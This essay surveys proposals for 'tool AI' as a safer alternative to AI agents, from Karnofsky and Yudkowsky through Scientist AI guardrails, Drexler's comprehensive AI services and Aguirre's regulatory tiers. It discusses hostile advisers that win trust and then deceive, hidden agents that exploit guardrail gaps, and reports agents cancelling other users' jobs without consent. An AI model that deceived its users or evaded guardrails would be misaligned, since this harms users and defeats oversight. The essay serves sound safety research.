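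Some people had told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replies that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replies that it would work with the data it had, and could recommend collecting more.

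The last objection is that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky doesn't deny this, but says the remedy would be security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents, since anyone reckless enough to launch one would also ignore a theory of how to build safe ones. His proposal therefore shows how to build something safer but doesn't give people a reason to choose it over an agent.

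### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, published a reply later in 2012. He accepted that a question-answering planner might be the best design, and made four points.

Karnofsky thought a tool would make the institute's own work unnecessary. Yudkowsky addressed this point first, replying that a tool and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans, and some representation of what the user wants. The people who build a safe tool would therefore need almost the same skills as those who build a safe agent.

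Yudkowsky's second point was that "just make suggestions" is easier to say in English than to turn into a program. Even Google Maps can't examine every route, and a general planner would have far more plans to choose from. It would need shortcuts, and these would influence which plans it found. He compared this with solving a Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A planner that could make such discoveries would have to do original research and write its own code, not just score a list of routes.

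Explaining the plan is also difficult. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of lines of play. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check it. Programmers could tell the planner to choose explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on a person. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a planner that tells a patient he is certain to die, which makes him despair and die, so the prediction comes true.

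Yudkowsky's third point was that tool AI had not seemed the obvious answer to earlier researchers such as Marvin Minsky, so the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss it. He also disputed that most software gives advice. Many programs act without a person's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car's stability control brakes a wheel. MCAS was another such program, and it moved the tail of the 737 MAX without the pilots' approval.

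Finally, he argued that the choice between a tool and an agent was a technical question that society needed full-time specialists to answer.

In the comments, Karnofsky suggested a tool version of AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations. Yudkowsky replied that each of those programs predicts only what AIXI's sensors will register next. One might represent the world as atoms and another in a form no person would recognise, so the tool would have no readable account of a plan's consequences to display. Karnofsky answered that programmers regularly build good displays for complicated software, such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He added that the system that won Netflix's contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, which would make it much harder to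 work out the reasons for its output. Karnofsky suspected that the system's builders could see why it recommended what it did.

Later evidence favors Yudkowsky on this point. People can read the move Stockfish recommends and its score, but not its network's reasons for choosing it, and KataGo displays near-certainty of winning in some positions where it is about to lose.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

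The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared tools with three kinds of agent in the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Type | What it does | A danger Bostrom sees |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Its owner gains great power and may use it foolishly |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | People can only partly confine it, because it has to act |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims on its own | People can't confine it, and must get its aims right first time |
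| Tool | Computes, without a design that gives it goals | A powerful search may find a harmful solution, or a harmful way of searching |

Bostrom worries that a tool could find a plan that meets its formal criteria but isn't what its users intended, even if the program doesn't want anything. Researchers once used an automated search, modelled on evolution, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that seemed to work without a component it should have needed. It was using its own tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which met the researchers' formal test but was not what they had in mind. Someone who carried out a far more powerful program's plan might discover a similar trick too late.

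The search itself could also cause trouble. A program that manages its own search intelligently might find that more computers would help and plan to get them. Bostrom therefore suggests that building an agent on purpose, with goals that people can inspect, may be safer than getting one by accident.

### Speed and intelligence

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons people would not stick to tools.

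One is competition, because an agent acts as soon as it has finished calculating, while a tool waits for a person to read its advice and decide. Suppose the calculation takes one second and the decision a minute. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total only from 61 seconds to 60.1, but removing the person as well cuts it to a tenth of a second. A firm that waits for people to decide will then lose business to one that doesn't.

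Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can also choose what to learn from, what to calculate and which experiments to run. Suppose a program has to find a hidden boundary between 1 and 1,024, and each example tells it whether one number is above or below the boundary. If the program picks the numbers itself, it can halve the range each time and finish in ten steps, whereas it will usually need hundreds if the numbers are random.

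The market has largely borne out the first argument. In 2025 companies deployed many more AI agents and gave them more autonomy. Early in 2026 the agent program OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Revenues from the most advanced AI models rose by over 400% in a year, although that figure includes chatbots, so it doesn't show how much customers pay for autonomy. Buyers care about reliability and security as well as speed, and in 2026 doubts about whether agents were reliable and secure were still among the main obstacles to their use.

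The evidence for the second argument is more mixed. KataGo generated its own training games and became stronger than any human it could have imitated. But language models acquired very broad abilities mainly by predicting text that people had written, before companies trained them to work as agents.

KataGo also shows that the argument covers two kinds of freedom, choosing what to calculate and acting on the outside world. It chose which positions to examine during training and still does during a game, but its only outside action is to place a stone. A program may need to choose its own calculations to become intelligent, but it may not need permission to act on the results. The two freedoms are harder to separate in laboratory experiments, because someone has to carry them out, but a scientist could do that after reading the program's proposal.

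### An adviser that wants the player to lose

Even a program that can only send messages can do harm if it has a hidden aim and people follow its advice. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed studying this danger with narrow systems. A chess player would receive advice from a much stronger program designed either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player would know the probability of each but not which kind of program was giving the advice, and would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it.

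The experiment needs four AI players: the person's stand-in, the two kinds of adviser, and an opponent. All four would learn through huge numbers of games, and humans could replace the stand-in later. To measure how much the advice matters, the player would pick a move before hearing the adviser, then keep it or switch to a suggested one. Miller and colleagues especially want to know how low the chance that an adviser is friendly must fall before players ignore the advice altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%.

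The player would notice terrible moves, so Miller and colleagues expect a hostile adviser to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good and the punishment comes several moves later. It may have to give good advice first to earn trust, but too much good advice could win the player the game. A friendly adviser's best move may look strange to a weaker player, and a hostile adviser can copy any reassurance the friendly one gives.

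Whether good advice is a reason to trust the adviser depends on how much a liar could gain later. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player opens two of many doors in turn, and an adviser recommends a door each time. Suppose one door hides a prize worth 10, another hides a prize worth 1, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly adviser recommends the door with the larger prize first. A player who finds that prize can safely trust the second recommendation, because a liar would not give away 10 to cheat the player out of 1.

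Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap, and the player loses 100 if they open it second. A liar will give up 10 to cause a loss of 100, so it too points to the large prize first. The player can't tell from this good advice whether the adviser is honest. Similarly, years of useful answers from an AI adviser would be weak evidence that it would be honest on the one question where deception would benefit it most.

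*Deception Chess* describes a small version of the experiment, run with human advisers in November 2023. The player had three advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The organiser roughly estimated the player's rating at 800 to 900, the advisers' at up to about 1600, and the computer opponent's at 1200 to 1300. By the standard rating formula, the player's expected score without help was about 9%.

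The player won, but afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice for most of the game and planned to betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed first. At one point the liar made up a warning that the player's queen might get trapped. The danger turned out to be real, and the warning saved him from a possible disaster. Later the honest adviser recommended a strong pawn move, and everyone distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice.

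The player had concentrated on judging moves instead of advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. That is encouraging for tool AI, since a user may not need to know whether a program is honest to recognise a good plan. But the user has to be able to follow the arguments. In the second game, the player was a near-beginner whose advisers were so much stronger that he could discuss little beyond general principles with them. Short of time, he took a rook on a liar's advice while the honest adviser protested. He lost his queen on the next move, and later lost the game. The organiser never got beyond these two games, which are too few to establish how often deception works.

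*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a larger experiment, a randomised trial in which 233 people rated several options before and after talking to an AI system. When the researchers had given the system a hidden aim, people's preferences shifted towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Equipping it with established manipulation techniques as well did not increase the harm, so the hidden aim was enough to cause it. Because the researchers supplied that aim, the trial doesn't show that a tool of the kind Karnofsky described would develop one.

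Miller and colleagues also suggest letting a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) identifies a weakness in such debates. The rules reward a winning argument, but many arguments may win, and a debater can choose among them to serve some other aim. Rewarding debaters for reporting accurate probabilities doesn't reliably fix this. If accuracy earns a debater one point and a slanted report earns it two towards its hidden aim, the debater will still slant the report. A designer can try to make the reward for accuracy outweigh the hidden aim, but may not know how large the reward must be. The alternative is to build an adviser that has no such aim.

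### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out a plan for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world instead of acting on it. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author and a pioneer of neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

Bengio and his coauthors argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control. A narrow system has limited intelligence, and they accept that some narrow agents may be safe to use, although several of them could still work together against people's wishes. Scientist AI would have broad intelligence but no goals, and it would affect the world only by giving probabilities.

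The design combines a *world model*, which proposes theories that explain the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine outputs the probability that Y is true.

The world model gives each theory a weight that depends on how simple the theory is and how well it fits:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

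The inference machine should then average the predictions of all the theories in proportion to their weights. Suppose theory A takes 20 bits to write down and theory B takes 22, so B starts with a quarter of A's weight. If the observed data are four times as probable under B, the two end up with equal weight. Suppose also that A predicts no heart damage from a new drug, while B predicts it in 40% of patients. If these are the only two theories, the system should report a 20% risk, whereas a system that used only the simpler theory would report no risk.

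Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would approximate both steps. The world model can generate as many made-up examples as computing time allows, and the inference machine can learn from them. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well requires a large network, which can learn from games generated using the rules. This partly answers Gwern's second argument, because the system gets new training data without acting on the world.

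Scientist AI could also help researchers choose experiments. An additional network would propose those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right, and people would decide whether to run them. Bengio and colleagues think narrow versions may often be enough, since most research concerns a single field.

The design also deals with part of Yudkowsky's complaint about AIXI. Scientist AI's theories would consist of statements about causes, in ordinary or formal language, which people could question step by step. It would also separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A language model trained on many confident falsehoods learns to produce more of them. Scientist AI should instead treat the truth of X as one possible reason why someone wrote it, alongside error and dishonesty. The inference machine would still be a neural network, and the paper says people won't be able to interpret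 all its quick judgements.

Bengio and colleagues know that others may build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail considers the plausible meanings of its safety rules and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If the probability is above a set limit, it blocks the action. No person has to approve each step, so this removes the delay that made tools uncompetitive in Gwern's first argument. But the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could make it expensive.

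A guardrail also does more than advise, even if its only outputs are "allow" and "block". Blocking is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and a self-driving car can't just stop making decisions on a motorway. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest handing over to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits. The safety of the general system would then depend on having a narrow, checkable one in reserve.

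The 2025 paper lays out a research plan and does not report on a working system. Researchers had used the methods it relies on only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail, though they expected it to be less reliable than the full design.

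### How agency could return

A forecaster can influence events even if it has no goals. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic, and they will panic if a trusted AI puts the risk above 50%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should give, even though publishing the 90% forecast could ruin the bank.

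Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the forecast. That question has a single answer, 5%, but releasing the forecast may change what happens. A second copy of the system would therefore judge whether releasing it could cause harm.

Imaginary questions of this kind bring a mathematical problem with them. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

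If X is impossible, a probability conditional on X is zero divided by zero, and every answer fits the training objective equally well. A hidden agent inside the network could then pick whichever answer suited it. The guardrail would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions.

Such an agent might also form during training, especially if the system's success depended on what happened in the outside world. A program trained to make accurate forecasts for years to come could do better by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues would train Scientist AI on fixed data, so that it could improve its score only by changing its internal numbers. It would keep no memory between questions, and it would be deterministic, meaning that the same question would always get the same answer. People could therefore replay any answer, although they could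 never list them all.

A theory could carry a hidden agenda too. Bengio and colleagues argue that the preference for short theories makes this less likely, because ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset. The extra planning would also use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This is a reasonable argument against an agenda added to an otherwise good theory, but it is less reassuring when the data concern people or other AI systems, because a good theory must then describe agents anyway. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

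These arguments apply most strongly to a perfectly trained system. Bengio and colleagues show that more computation should bring a real system closer to that ideal, but its search for theories may still miss some. They compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, since there may always be another peak to find. If training misses the one theory under which an action is dangerous, the guardrail will underestimate the risk.

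An agent under a guardrail would also have a reason to look for such mistakes, as the attacking program did with KataGo. Extra search reduced KataGo's losses but didn't end them. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail spend more time on doubtful cases, use stricter limits when it is uncertain, and learn from attacks as they happen. Until someone tests a guardrail against an opponent trained to beat it, its average accuracy will be weak evidence of how well it would hold up.

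The simplest way to bring agency back works even if the system has no faults. A user can ask which action would best achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, and the program and the system together would be an agent even though the system itself has no goals. Anyone with access to the code of Karnofsky's tool could also turn it into an agent by rewriting its second step.

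Bengio and colleagues reply that a guardrail could refuse dangerous questions, but they don't think technical measures are enough, and they also call for laws and international treaties. Karnofsky took a similar position in 2012, saying that stopping people from launching unsafe agents was a matter of security. Users can always make a general adviser part of an agent, whereas a chess engine used the same way would still only play chess.

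## Many narrow services in place of one general system: Drexler's proposal

Karnofsky's tool and Scientist AI would both answer almost any question, so people could turn either into an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an early nanotechnology theorist then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed getting the same range of abilities from many specialised systems. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

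A service does one task, such as translating a document, with limited resources in a limited time, and then stops. A translation service may contain a lot of information about history and chemistry because that helps it translate, so a service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. "Comprehensive" means that the services together can do whatever a general AI could. No fixed set of services could cover every future task, so some of them develop new services.

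### Designing a drug

Drexler uses medical research as a test case to answer the worry that a general agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on.

Suppose a company wants a pill that blocks a certain protein. Under a scheme like the one Drexler describes for engineering design, services might divide the work as follows, with limits invented for illustration.

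| Service | What it does | When it stops | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Turns the request into measurable requirements | When the list is complete | Whether the list matches what they want |
| Search | Proposes molecules | After 10,000 molecules or one day | Nothing |
| Modelling | Predicts whether each molecule will work and whether it is toxic | After scoring each molecule once | Nothing |
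| Review | Several separately built services look for faults in the best 50 | After one report each | Which molecules to make, and how much to spend |
| Testing | Runs laboratory robots that try the chosen molecules on cells | At the end of the approved list | Whether to test on animals, and later on patients |
| Development | Builds a better toxicity model if the results contradict the predictions | When its training budget runs out | Whether to use the new model |

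People make the decisions about money, living subjects and patients, where Drexler thinks oversight matters most and the law often already requires it. Each service has a narrower task than curing patients. The search service, for example, finishes when it delivers its list, whether or not any patient recovers.

### Why services might be safer

An agent with a goal for the distant future has reasons to gather resources, protect itself and stop people changing its aims, because these things help with almost any such goal. This is true even if the agent works on a narrow subject. Marvin Minsky pointed out around 1990 that an agent trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything it could reach into chess computers. Drexler therefore relies on limits to time and resources, under which a translation system that only has to finish one document, for example, gains nothing by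 acquiring a second data centre.

Drexler adds that developers will train services to be fast and cheap to run as well as good, so the services will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is plausible where developers measure the wasted effort, but training can't penalise it otherwise.

Drexler also keeps development separate from use. A finished service doesn't rewrite itself, so people can test the exact version they will release, and a faulty new version needn't replace the old one.

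Services can also check each other. If several propose answers and others look for faults, a deception succeeds only if every critic misses it or joins in. Drexler would make this unlikely by using many critics with different training and opposing tasks, and giving them no memory of earlier cases. If each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous molecule and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4^5), but if they share the same blind spot, the figure stays at 40%. Even systems from different developers can make the same mistake, as when several Go programs from different teams misjudged the same ring of stones.

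Drexler doesn't claim that services would be completely safe. Criminals could use them, companies could use them to make addictive products, and someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. A group of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, a danger he leaves for further study.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Yampolskiy favours Drexler's approach because narrow systems are "individually more controllable", but adds that in combination they may act as a general AI. His argument from finite choices supports control of each system, but if the combination acts as a general AI, his argument that nobody can test a general AI applies to it. He also writes in the same paper that "multiple AIs are harder to make safe, not easier", though he is discussing superintelligent systems there.

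An example with two small services shows the problem. Suppose a synthesis service and a testing service share a robot arm and a measuring instrument. The synthesis service reserves the arm, then the instrument, does its work and releases both. The testing service does the same but reserves the instrument first. Each service has three states: it holds nothing, one item or both. Anyone who checks either service by itself will find that it always finishes.

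| | Testing holds nothing | Testing holds the instrument | Testing holds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthesis holds nothing** | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| **Synthesis holds the arm** | Fine | Stuck | Impossible |
| **Synthesis holds both** | Fine | Impossible | Impossible |

In the middle square, each service waits for the item the other holds, and neither ever finishes. Checking the services separately covers 3 + 3 = 6 states and misses this deadlock. Checking them together requires looking at 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. With 20 services of this size, the separate checks cover 60 states, but there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

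People can still rule out this fault without listing the combinations, by numbering the shared items and making every service reserve them in ascending order. The service holding the highest-numbered item in use can then only request items with higher numbers, which are all free. It can therefore finish and release what it holds, so the group never gets stuck, however many services there are.

People can write rules for what passes between separate services, which is a good reason to prefer them to one opaque system. But each rule prevents only one kind of fault. It is much harder to write a rule that stops the services from jointly pursuing a harmful goal, or even to specify what that would mean. Services that develop new services make checking harder still, because someone would have to repeat the check after each addition or limit what the new service can connect to.

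### Whether one integrated system would win

Richard Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubts that people can divide every task into separate parts. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that work. Systems trained as a whole were already outperforming ones whose parts people had designed. And if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities into a single system.

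Drexler argues that a single system would still have to perform the same subtasks. An AI that designs aircraft has to interpret the request, generate designs and test them, and putting all this inside one network only makes it harder to inspect. He also expects specialised parts to be easier to train and reuse. For instance, a system trained on playgrounds will have had many examples of children chasing balls, which may be rare in training data from roads alone.

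Language models have since strengthened Ngo's side of the argument, because a single model can translate, write programs and discuss chemistry. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In 2023 Drexler accepted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models weakened his argument about complexity. He still thought the idea of services fitted how people used language models, because they adapted a general model to a bounded job through further training or instructions. He also knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be safer or more valuable.

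A service made this way is easier to build than one trained from scratch, but it has less of the safety Drexler first described. It may still have general abilities, and Drexler warned that a prompt could make a language model play the part of an agent with harmful aims. In a more recent essay, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) discusses, he again describes AI as an ecology of systems and considers the institutions people need to direct it.

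### Where a goal could come from

Even if every service is bounded, something has to decide which ones to use. Ngo argues that a system able to choose services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for a long time. If the system had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

Drexler would divide management into bounded tasks too, such as asking users what they want, choosing services and monitoring quality. This works only if the limits apply to the whole project as well as to each task. In the drug example, a manager told to get a pill approved by any means could call the search service a million times without breaking the service's one-day limit.

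The manager could be a person, but Ngo expects companies to remove people who can't improve on an AI's decisions. A company might then tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value, the kind of open-ended goal Drexler wanted to avoid. Gwern's argument about the delays caused by waiting for people also suggests that companies would remove them. Drexler replies that speed matters most in carrying out decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, and much less in choosing a strategy. Governments revise nuclear strategy over decades, even though it includes plans for an immediate response. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also give people excellent options to choose from.

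This reply explains why leaders could keep control, but it doesn't show that all of them would choose to. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that giving the combined system control and an open-ended goal would be dangerous, and considers this the most relevant threat. Ngo accepts that services will probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before anyone builds a single superhuman AI, and that services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than such an AI. But he doubts that people would stop at building services.

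### A team that nobody checks as a whole

Two studies from 2026 tested how AI agents behave when they divide up work. Both used general language models, so they are an imperfect test of Drexler's proposal. Some of the agents cancelled another service's jobs, which a specialised toxicity model couldn't do. But unlike a general model, it also couldn't notice that the whole project was going wrong.

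Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

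Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers who couldn't message each other. All nine agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated most arrangements about 30 times with each of five models from the AI company Anthropic. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, though. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

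Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, with results averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of the difference remains after adjusting statistically for those three behaviours.

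| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and had permission to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the document, which described what the whole system had to achieve. The document didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Only the safety lead and the document together worked reliably, and even then a gap of 8 points remained for one model on the news task.

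The adjustment shows an association but doesn't prove a cause. It relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts, and it explained the gap on the news task much less well. Still, the successful remedy fits the robot arm example, because in both cases someone has to check the combination.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for dangers to the whole system. That counts against relying on reviewers, but Drexler asked for diverse critics, and these reviewers all ran on the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed. The safety lead is also an awkward remedy for his proposal, because it gives one agent an overview of everything and the power to change it, much like the overseer that worried Ngo.

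### Agents that serve different people

The services in the drug example all work for one company. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a limited resource. They compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

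The table gives results for two Anthropic models when the team's agents could message each other. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
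| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request. The coordinator fulfilled that request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes varied. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good result for the group can hide harm to one of its members.

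Among the personal assistants, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent paid before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns fulfilled the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference. Ordinary code enforces the payment rule whatever the agents do, as it does the rule for reserving equipment.

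Separate agents don't always do worse. When every agent in the clinic had clear instructions to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator didn't have those instructions, so the result shows that people can improve a team but doesn't show that a team is the better design. The improvement also depends on someone having authority over all the agents. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when different people's agents interact in shared software, there may be nobody to appoint a lead or write common instructions.

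## Banning general systems and building tools: the proposal of Aguirre and Tegmark

Drexler's services might be safer than a single general system, but his plan has no rule to stop companies from building one. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes rules that would stop them. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, another physicist and co-founder, has made a similar proposal. Both want companies to build "tool AI" instead of general systems. Their tools may act, as a self-driving car does, and not only give advice as Karnofsky's did.

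### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre judges a system by three properties:

- **Autonomy:** it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

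When Aguirre wrote, only people combined autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program without autonomy does nothing until someone acts, one without generality works only in its own field, and one without intelligence performs worse than an expert. Aguirre argues that a program with all three could replace people instead of helping them, and that nobody could control it if its abilities were superhuman.

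Aguirre worries least about tools that have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, is highly capable. Aguirre calls AlphaGo "very controllable". Judging by KataGo, another Go program, people can control what such a program is able to do, since it can only place stones, but not how well it plays in every position.

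The rules become stricter as a system gains more of the properties. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use; may include a safety case |
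| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The only outright ban is in the last row, and countries could agree to lift it. A system with all three properties would be legal if its developer could guarantee its safety. Aguirre expects that companies won't build such systems until they can guarantee their safety.

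In 2025 Aguirre counted GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The leading models of late 2026 work for hours as agents and match experts in many fields, so they would probably belong in tier 3. The proposal would therefore restrict products that companies already sell.

### Limits on computing power

Regulators would find it hard to measure generality, but they can count calculations. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre proposes limits on the total number of calculations that go into an AI's output, including those used to train it, and on how fast the AI runs.

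| Rule | Total (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report the system | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Small systems can avoid the strictest liability | 10^26 or a lower limit | 10^19 or a lower limit |
| Hard cap | 10^27 | 10^20 |

About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the reporting speed, and they would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach the reporting total. No model had reached the hard cap on the total by March 2025, and GPT-4 had used about 2×10^25 operations.

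The speed cap is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 could produce text at human speed with 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, needed about 10^20 operations a second to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a person.

The total also includes operations spent on other models that contribute to the training. Suppose a company spends 9×10^26 operations on a large model, then 2×10^26 on training a small model to imitate the large model's answers. The small model's total is 1.1×10^27, which is over the cap.

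Governments would enforce these limits through the chip industry. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Designers such as Nvidia could add controls like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone:

- A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A chip could stop after a licensed amount of work until a regulator renewed the licence.
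- A chip could show roughly where it was by answering a coded message. If the reply came back within 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light.

The United States would start by asking companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and other chip-making countries, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee it. The agency could lower the cap as AI methods improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

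### Who pays for harm

New regulations take years, so Aguirre would begin by changing the law on liability. In the United States, a developer usually has to pay for harm only if it was at fault. If a system was strong in all three properties, Aguirre would make its developer pay even if the developer had been careful, as the law already does for explosives. All the companies responsible for the system would share the liability and settle among themselves who owed what. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could lead to criminal charges.

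A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so the existing rules would still apply. Companies would then have a financial reason to build tools.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. No company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and Aguirre accepts that preventing harm on that scale will take regulation.

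### Tegmark's guarantee

Tegmark published his version on the forum LessWrong in October 2024, in a post called *The Hopium Wars*. It defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals. By this definition, even AGI would become a tool if people learned to control it. Until then, Tegmark would treat it like a drug that regulators haven't approved. He would also restrict its development, as governments do with research that could cause a pandemic.

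Tegmark wants developers to give a quantitative safety guarantee. He points out that a jet engine's failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown below 0.0001% per year. In his chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre also asks for a number and a reason to believe it.

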